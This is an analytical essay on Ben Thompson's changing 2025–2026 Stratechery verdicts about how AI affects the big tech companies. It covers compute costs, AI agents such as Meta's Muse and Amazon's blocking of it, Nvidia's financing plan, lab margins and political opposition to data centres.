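In August 2025 Thompson questioned the method behind his verdicts. His new argument, in Stratechery's *Paradigm Shifts and the Winner's Curse*, was that winning one era handicaps a company in the next. His main examples were Microsoft and Nokia. Microsoft thought it could extend Windows to phones, and held back Office for the iPhone until it had finished a touch version for Windows. Nokia had the industry's best supply chain and sold far more phones than Samsung in 2007. Thompson thinks it should have adopted Android and kept competing on those strengths, but it wanted to own the operating system. Samsung adopted Android, copied the iPhone and thrived.

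He heard something similar in that summer's earnings calls. Tim Cook of Apple and Andy Jassy of Amazon both said that AI was at an early stage, and both pointed to their own chips and their customers' data. Their arguments were plausible, but each executive was predicting an AI era that would reward what his company already did well. Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, might prove both executives wrong. A business that uses an agent in place of an employee can afford to pay a lot for a better one, so Amazon's low costs might matter less than its lack of a leading model.

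Thompson then imagined writing his 2023 essay in 2007. He would have predicted that Nokia would be fine once it had a modern operating system, and that Google was in danger because it needed people to click links on a large screen. He concluded that he should have been alarmed about Apple and Amazon from the start, though he wasn't ready to declare either doomed.

The history Thompson cites supports a weaker rule. As he noted in his 2023 essay, established companies came to lead both mobile and cloud computing. Samsung was already a large phone maker, and even Microsoft recovered by moving to the cloud. The rule's prediction also depends on which companies count as winners. Thompson begins by saying that Apple and Google won mobile, then replaces Google with Amazon as one of the era's two defining companies. If he had kept Google, his rule would have implied trouble for the company whose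 response to AI he had come to admire. In his own examples, the survivors were the companies willing to copy a rival or give up a losing product, and that willingness is hard to identify in advance.

### The five companies in 2026

Thompson revised several verdicts again in 2026. The table compares them with the results that the companies reported that autumn.

| Company | January 2023 | June 2025 | Latest view, 2026 | Autumn 2026 results |
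|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Gains from cheap models on its devices | Core business safe, AI poor | Strong hardware, possible blind spot about apps | Hardware doing very well despite memory problems |
| Google | Search at risk | Search still at risk, AI better than expected | More aggressive than people think | Search revenue up 12% to $63.35 billion |
| Meta | Gains from better ads and recommendations | Gains, but more exposed | Big opportunity in shopping agents | Heavy spending on computing |
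| Microsoft | Best placed of all | Well placed, less secure | Clear strategy, lower costs | Faster growth at Azure |
| Amazon | Gains in cloud computing | Much stronger | Protected by its physical business | Strong AI demand, very high spending |

The verdict on Amazon changed because AI workloads had changed. Stratechery's *Amazon's Durability*, from May 2026, recalls a 2023 warning by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AWS would fall behind because of its own chips and networking. Thompson thinks the warning was right at the time, because most AI computing then went to training, which needs thousands of tightly linked Nvidia chips. Inference has since become the larger market, and for inference a single server can hold a model's parameters. Agents also need many ordinary processors, and AWS is good at dividing work among different kinds of machine. Thompson now considers Amazon's third-generation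 Trainium chip "decent", so he expects AWS to have a lasting cost advantage in inference.

Nine months earlier, Thompson had cited agents as a reason to worry about Amazon's focus on cost. The two arguments are compatible if Amazon can get leading models from someone else, as it does from Anthropic. Amazon's continued strength would then depend on Anthropic, a newcomer that also takes investment from Google and runs on Google's chips. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, found strong AI demand and "monstrous" spending at Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet. Strong demand alone doesn't mean the spending will earn a good return.

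Microsoft needs AI computing for its own software as well as for its customers, a conflict that Amazon mostly avoids. Thompson reports that Azure missed its growth projections early in 2026 because Microsoft kept more capacity for itself. Microsoft also gave up Azure's exclusive right to resell OpenAI's API, which Thompson had urged it to secure permanently. Exclusivity had been hurting OpenAI's prospects, and therefore the value of Microsoft's large stake in the company.

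In *AI*, Stratechery's running index of his articles on the subject, Thompson was praising Microsoft's clear strategy and lower costs by August. Azure's growth was accelerating in October, according to Parekh's *‘Pulling Out All the Stops’ in AI* (2026). But when capacity is short, Azure's growth reflects both demand and how much computing Microsoft leaves for customers.

*Amazon's Durability* ends with a new general rule. Thompson suspects that companies are less vulnerable to AI if they deal more with the physical world and, secondarily, if they feel secure in their control of distribution. Apple sells devices and Amazon ships goods, so neither needs to own a leading model, but Google and Meta do because their users can easily leave.

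This reverses part of the original appeal of Aggregation Theory. Free distribution let Google and Facebook reach everyone, and it lets a better chatbot do the same. But the rule fits only five companies, and Thompson proposed it after seeing how they had behaved. Under the rule, Apple's and Amazon's confidence is also justified, but in 2025 he presented the same confidence as a possible symptom of past success.

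Apple tested the rule in June 2026, when it demonstrated a new assistant, Siri AI. In *The iPhone's Last Stand* (2026), Thompson describes a demonstration in which Siri set a reminder to enter a lottery for concert tickets. He points out that a state-of-the-art assistant would have entered the lottery for the user. He still thinks Siri will satisfy most consumers, who mainly want a chatbot, and will benefit from knowing what is on their phones.

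By then Thompson had abandoned much of his original reasoning about Apple. In 2023 he expected it to gain by running models on its devices, but by 2026 he thought that servers would do most inference, partly because agents need so much memory. His advice that Apple work with OpenAI had also turned out badly. Apple sued OpenAI in July over alleged theft of trade secrets, and Thompson and Sharp, in *earnings and learnings*, describe the suit as an attempt to kill OpenAI's hardware division. Local AI got some unexpected help in October, when Thompson reported that Meta was working with Apple to let people run Meta's new open model on their own machines.

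In *The iPhone Duo, The Intelligent Personal Hub, Apple Watch Audio Intelligence* (2026), Thompson suggested that Apple's biggest AI blind spot might be its belief in the primacy of apps. If agents do the work, people have less reason to open an app. Apple's results don't yet show whether he is right. In November Thompson wrote that its hardware business seemed to be doing better than ever, but people may buy a phone or a Mac for reasons other than Siri. He had also concluded in August that a lack of chips was limiting Apple's earnings, which makes the results harder to interpret.

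Meta lacked a cloud business to pay for its computing while it developed AI products. In May, Thompson noted that investors had loved Google's results and hated Meta's because Google was already earning money from its AI investments, even though Meta's core business was more impressive. He found Meta's August results a little disappointing and its promises about future products more disconcerting. He became much more positive after Meta launched Muse, a personal agent. By late November, in *Agentic Commerce and Cart Construction*, Thompson (2026) was calling shopping agents Meta's "big opportunity". Meta's advertising revenue is a poor test of that claim because it includes gains from the older AI that recommends posts and selects ads.

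Google's results are the most direct test of a 2023 forecast. Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit a Five-Year High, and Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, reports that search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter to $63.35 billion, down from 19% growth in the first. The number of searches grew at its fastest rate in five years. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found in Alphabet's filing that paid clicks rose 8% and the price of each click rose 4%, which together account for the 12%. Google's chief business officer said that AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, makes less money than traditional search. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% the next day, according to Betteridge (2026), in *Ten Blue Links “who’s afraid of the ten blue links?” edition*.

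The executive's statement is close to what Thompson meant by disruption in Google's case. The revenue figure is weaker evidence, because what Search would have earned without chatbots is unknown, and advertising also rises and falls with the economy. Librarian Capital (2026), in *Alphabet*, attributes the slowdown to factors other than AI and points out that AI searches bring in money. The fall in the share price can't be attributed to AI Mode alone either, because Alphabet earned $2.12 a share when analysts expected about $3.01 (TechSpot, *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%*, 2026).

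Google's cloud revenue also rose 103% to about $31 billion, partly because Google was selling its TPU chips, according to Parekh. Quarterly revenue was about $16 billion higher than a year earlier in cloud and about $7 billion higher in Search. The cloud growth counts against Thompson's doubts in 2024 about the value of Google's integration, and supports his 2025 view that its best new opportunity was the cloud. It may be weaker evidence of Google's appeal to ordinary businesses, since Thompson suspected in May that the return on its AI investment "might be all Anthropic".

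In November Thompson compared Google's earnings miss to one of Facebook's and called it "a credit to Google". He thought Google was being more aggressive than people recognised. Unlike Kodak, Google is itself offering users the less profitable product, and its Search revenue is still growing.

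## Computing costs, AI agents and the division of profit, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025 Doug O'Laughlin, who writes the newsletter Fabricated Knowledge, said that "the era of Aggregation Theory is behind us". He was responding to OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering and does better with more computing. O'Laughlin thought that only economics would limit how far such models could improve. Internet companies had been able to build infrastructure, attract users and make money because each additional user cost them almost nothing. But *AI Makes Marginal Cost Real Again* explains that a language model uses chip time, memory bandwidth and electricity in proportion to the text it processes. Costs therefore rise with use, and O'Laughlin expected hyperscalers to need ever more capital.

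Thompson himself had warned about the marginal costs of AI in 2023, but in April 2026 he argued in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* that the real constraint was opportunity cost. Marginal costs matter, he wrote, because they set a floor under prices. If each additional widget costs a factory $10 to make, its owner will keep making widgets at any price above $10, even if the sales never pay for the factory. The owner of an AI chip has already paid most of its cost, and electricity is a small fraction of the total, so the owner will run the chip all the time and only has to decide whom it will serve.

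Microsoft had just faced this decision. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said Azure would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters. Microsoft gave many of them to its own software and researchers instead, because its own products have higher margins and keep customers longer.

### A chip-hour with two possible buyers

Suppose a company can sell an hour of one chip's time to a business customer for $3, or use it for a consumer product that earns $2 from advertising. Electricity costs 20 cents either way. If the company has idle chips, it should serve both, because the consumer product adds $1.80 after electricity. If every chip is busy, serving consumers means turning away the business customer, which leaves the company $1 worse off.

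The company could save the consumer product by earning more from ads, or by using a smaller model that serves twice as many people per hour, bringing in $4. It could also rent another chip. If the rent were $2.50 an hour, the business customer would still be profitable, but the consumer product would lose 50 cents.

Thompson saw OpenAI in roughly this position. He had long considered ChatGPT's users a great advantage, but until advertising paid for them, they used computing that businesses would pay more for. He thought Meta could serve consumers with no opportunity cost because it had no cloud or business customers. Meta does have some opportunity cost, since it could rent out its chips or use them to improve its ads, but it is probably lower than OpenAI's. When Meta announced a platform for businesses in September, Thompson called the move "a big mistake".

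Thompson concluded in April that "owning demand will ultimately trump owning supply". He reasoned that distribution and transactions are still free, so the best product should win the most users, and their money will pay for computing. He cited Anthropic, which had secured a large share of Google's TPU chips even though Google makes competing models. OpenAI, however, was telling investors that its early computing deals gave it an advantage over Anthropic. Thompson doubted this but conceded that supply might matter most if more computing is what makes a product better.

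His reply revises the theory more than it defends it. In 2015 he had argued that an internet company could serve the top and bottom of a market together because its marginal cost and opportunity cost were both zero. When chips are scarce, the opportunity cost is no longer zero, and the company has the same reason as Christensen's incumbents to neglect customers who pay less. Thompson's prediction that the labs might leave consumers to Meta depends on this reasoning. In the revised theory, demand still gives a company power over suppliers, but only if its users bring in enough money to outbid other buyers of computing. Anthropic is also an awkward example, because it sells mainly to businesses, and Thompson says in the same essay that he never meant the theory to apply to business customers.

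### Agents as Aggregators

In *Apps, Agents, and Aggregation*, published in September, Thompson (2026) called agents "the ultimate Aggregators". Free publishing had given power to the companies that helped people find things to read, but doing things online still took effort, because users had to choose an app and learn how it worked. An agent is a model with its own computer, so it can operate apps and websites for its user, or write new ones. When Thompson asked Muse, Meta's agent, to organise the recipes he had saved on Instagram, it built him a recipe app in five minutes while he walked his dog.

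If people only give an AI agent a goal, they no longer care which service it uses to achieve it. Thompson expects apps to become replaceable suppliers to the agent, as publishers did to Google. He also expects most people to have only one agent, because it works better the more it knows about them and the more of their accounts it can use. Meta and Microsoft were the first to release agents that he thought fitted this role, and both companies already reach most consumers and office workers.

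Agents fit the part of the theory about users and suppliers much better than the part about costs. Meta gives each American user of Muse a free virtual machine, a share of a server that acts as a separate computer. Huxiu's *Meta Muse遭亚马逊封禁* (2026), a Chinese commentary, cites an unattributed estimate that 100 million users would require $30 billion to $50 billion of hardware. That is $300 to $500 per user, compared with about $13 per daily user for Meta's entire 2023 capital budget. The commentary also cites an optimistic forecast by the bank Jefferies that a billion users would produce $10.8 billion a year in subscriptions, about $11 each. Even if the hardware estimate is several times too high, Muse would need income beyond subscriptions.

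### Amazon blocks Muse

Mark Zuckerberg planned to earn that income from a small fee on purchases. But on 20 September, 12 days after Muse launched, Amazon stopped it from shopping on Amazon.com. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to leave its site out of the service. In statements quoted in *Amazon Blocks Meta's Muse AI Assistant* (Gruber, 2026), Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Gruber points out that Amazon couldn't stop a human assistant from shopping for an employer, but he suspects that Meta also keeps other companies' agents out of Facebook and Instagram. Amazon planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI as well, according to *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026).

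Amazon also had a commercial reason. It earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, Huxiu notes, and an agent that compares specifications and places an order doesn't look at ads.

Both companies had some influence over demand, because Muse's users told Meta what they wanted but also had Amazon accounts and were used to shopping there. Unlike a publisher that leaves Google, Amazon didn't lose a main route to its customers by excluding Muse, since those customers could open the Amazon app.

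Amazon's warehouses and delivery network gave those customers a reason to do so. Thompson called the block predictable and described these physical investments as a "moat" against AI. He thought this left room for a deal, since Amazon would still be valuable to an agent's users even if they never saw its store. For example, Muse could place orders that Amazon delivers, and Meta could make up for some of Amazon's lost advertising revenue. He also thought Meta needed Walmart to wait Amazon out. Walmart has its own stores and deliveries, so a refusal by Amazon would hurt Meta less if Muse could buy from Walmart.

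Two months later Thompson argued that completing the purchase was the least interesting part of shopping with an agent. His producer had spent weeks helping him plan a video studio, then filled an online cart with equipment and left him to click "buy". Thompson wants agents to do the same. He disagrees with Eric Seufert, an analyst who doubts that people will let outside agents shop for them and expects most such agents to recommend products, funded by ads. But if the user completes the purchase, Amazon's block matters less to Meta, and Meta can earn money by selling ads, which it already knows how to do.

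The sales figures don't settle the argument. Stripe, a payments company, reported that spending through agents on Black Friday was 95% higher than a week earlier, and that a third of the shoppers buying through agents were doing so for the first time. Stripe didn't report total spending, and Seufert suspected that the numbers were still tiny.

Thompson has a financial connection to this subject because Stripe, which sells a digital wallet that agents can use to pay, has sponsored Stratechery since 21 October 2026. In *Presented by Stripe* (Thompson, 2026), he says that his contract guarantees editorial independence, and he promises to disclose the relationship where it is relevant, as he did in the shopping article. He also admits that he was never truly objective about Stripe, because his business depends on it and he is friends with Patrick and John Collison, who run it.

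### Chips and cloud computing

Thompson's 2023 guess that Nvidia might be one of the biggest winners had come true by 2026, but he now saw threats to its margins. *Nvidia's Risky Business* (Thompson, 2026) describes the strain on its customers' finances. Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon had borrowed $194 billion by early July, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, and Alphabet was also raising $85 billion by selling shares.

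In August Nvidia announced a plan with six investment firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion for data centres that use its chips. Nvidia would provide up to 25% of the backing, based on the chips' expected future value. This would reduce lenders' risk, so they could charge customers less. Thompson considers this a kind of price cut, because Nvidia keeps its list prices and margins but could lose money if the chips lose value faster than expected. He compares the plan to the American railway bonds of the 1870s, which new kinds of investor bought shortly before a crash.

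Nvidia needs such offers partly because hyperscalers sell their own chips. Anthropic hasn't depended on Nvidia's CUDA software for years, and OpenAI is moving away from it for inference. Anthropic also buys chips outright for its own data centres. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic would receive more than 20% of Google's TPU shipments between mid-2026 and the end of 2027.

Google makes money from these sales even when the buyer competes with its Gemini models. Its cloud business had a 36% margin in the second quarter, up from 21% a year earlier. Thompson expects Google to make the largest total profit of any hyperscaler if computing becomes a commodity, because its chips are cheaper to use than Nvidia's.

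Jensen Huang left in November after 32 years as Nvidia's chief executive (Thompson and Sharp, 2026, *2026.46*), so he won't be the one to respond.

### Labs, open models and software companies

A lab can sell its product at a high margin and still struggle to keep the profit, as Anthropic's finances show. The *Financial Times* reported in September that Anthropic's gross margin was above 80%, before training costs and revenue shared with partners such as Amazon. In October the company filed its S-1, the document an American company publishes before selling shares to the public. Thompson concluded that the core business was very profitable but that "competition may eat all of the profits". Most of Anthropic's computing costs come from research, which it can't safely cut while OpenAI is training better models. Thompson had written in September that the company's claim to be profitable excluded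 training costs, then added a correction saying that it was profitable with them included.

Earlier in 2026 Thompson had been more confident about the labs. He thought a good agent required tight integration between a model and its harness, the software that gives it tools and keeps its notes. Under Christensen's law of conservation of attractive profits, the labs would profit because they made both. By September Thompson was wavering, as he explains in *Frontier Overhangs*, because he had built a harness himself and Microsoft was letting customers choose which company's model ran in its harness.

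Thompson found more evidence in the reception of Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic insisted on keeping customers' data for at least a month. Many customers objected, usage stayed fairly low, and the company dropped the rule for the next version. Thompson concluded that older models were good enough for customers to care about other things. An equally possible explanation is that OpenAI was offering them a strong alternative.

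Open models, many of them Chinese, push prices down because anyone with enough computing power can run them without paying a lab's markup. Anthropic accuses three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers and train their own models on them, a technique called distillation. Thompson believes this is a real problem, but notes that nearly everyone except the leading labs benefits from cheap models. By Spolsky's reasoning, Nvidia should want models to be a commodity so that more companies buy chips, and Huang has publicly defended open models. Thompson had urged Meta to release its Muse model openly for a similar reason, to weaken the labs that compete with Meta.

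But Thompson thinks people exaggerate the Chinese threat. The American labs can't meet demand, so they charge far more than their costs, which makes Chinese models look cheap. In an invented example, a task costs an American lab $1 and a Chinese lab $1.20, but the American lab charges $4 and the Chinese lab charges $2. The Chinese model is half the price, yet the American lab could undercut it if it had enough chips to serve everyone. Thompson gives no measured costs for either side. He argues that the American labs are cheaper to run because they have larger scale and better AI for managing their computers.

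Most of the pressure on software companies comes from the labs. A lab that only supplies a model is easy to replace, so Thompson thinks it has to deal with users directly, which means competing with the software companies that buy its models. Enterprise software companies lost nearly a trillion dollars in market value early in 2026. But Stripe's payment data from 72,000 software businesses outside AI showed their revenue growing faster, at more than 30% a year. Thompson cites this figure in an advertisement for Stripe, and the youngest companies grew fastest, so it is weak evidence about large firms such as Salesforce.

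### Opposition to data centres

On 4 November, the day after the American midterm elections, Thompson argued in *AI on the Ballot* that politics might keep computing scarce for much longer than he had expected. Voters had backed nearly every local measure against data centres. In Texas, which has more than a quarter of the data-centre capacity planned nationwide by 2030, the new governor had promised to halt construction, and her defeated opponent had already stopped issuing new permits. Companies can usually ease shortages of chips, memory and power by investing more, but it is harder to overcome a town's refusal that way.

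The table sets out whom Thompson expected scarcity to help and hurt.

| Group | Help | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | Their existing sites gain value, and they have an excuse to spend less | None listed |
| Nvidia | Customers pay more for chips that do more with the same power | Fewer data centres to supply, and weaker customers |
| Smaller cloud companies | Their approved sites gain value | New permits and money are harder to get |
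| Frontier labs | Less pressure to outspend each other on research | More dependence on hyperscalers |
| Open models | Buyers look for smaller models that suit the job | Inefficient models waste scarce computing |
| Apple | AI on devices matters more, and memory may get cheaper | None listed |
| Startups | None listed | Less cheap computing |

Thompson cautioned that elections encourage hasty predictions and that voters may change their minds. He wrote that China could also gain because it has plenty of electric power and can build more.

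The benefit to the labs is the least certain. A shortage limits how much computing they can buy in total, but they can still bid against each other for what exists, and the hyperscalers would then collect much of the profit. SemiAnalysis, which Dylan Patel founded, described a version of this in August, when it concluded that Google's cloud business had won its long contest with Gemini's researchers for computing, which meant more capacity for paying customers such as Anthropic. Startups would find it even harder to match those bids. In August Thompson had expected startups to disrupt established companies, because startups have little to lose by automating everything.

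Ordinary users could lose too. Cheap computing in the 2000s gave them many free internet services, and Thompson doubted that AI would soon bring more. In April he had dismissed marginal cost as the wrong way to think about AI, but he now wrote that AI would probably have "meaningful marginal costs for a long time to come".
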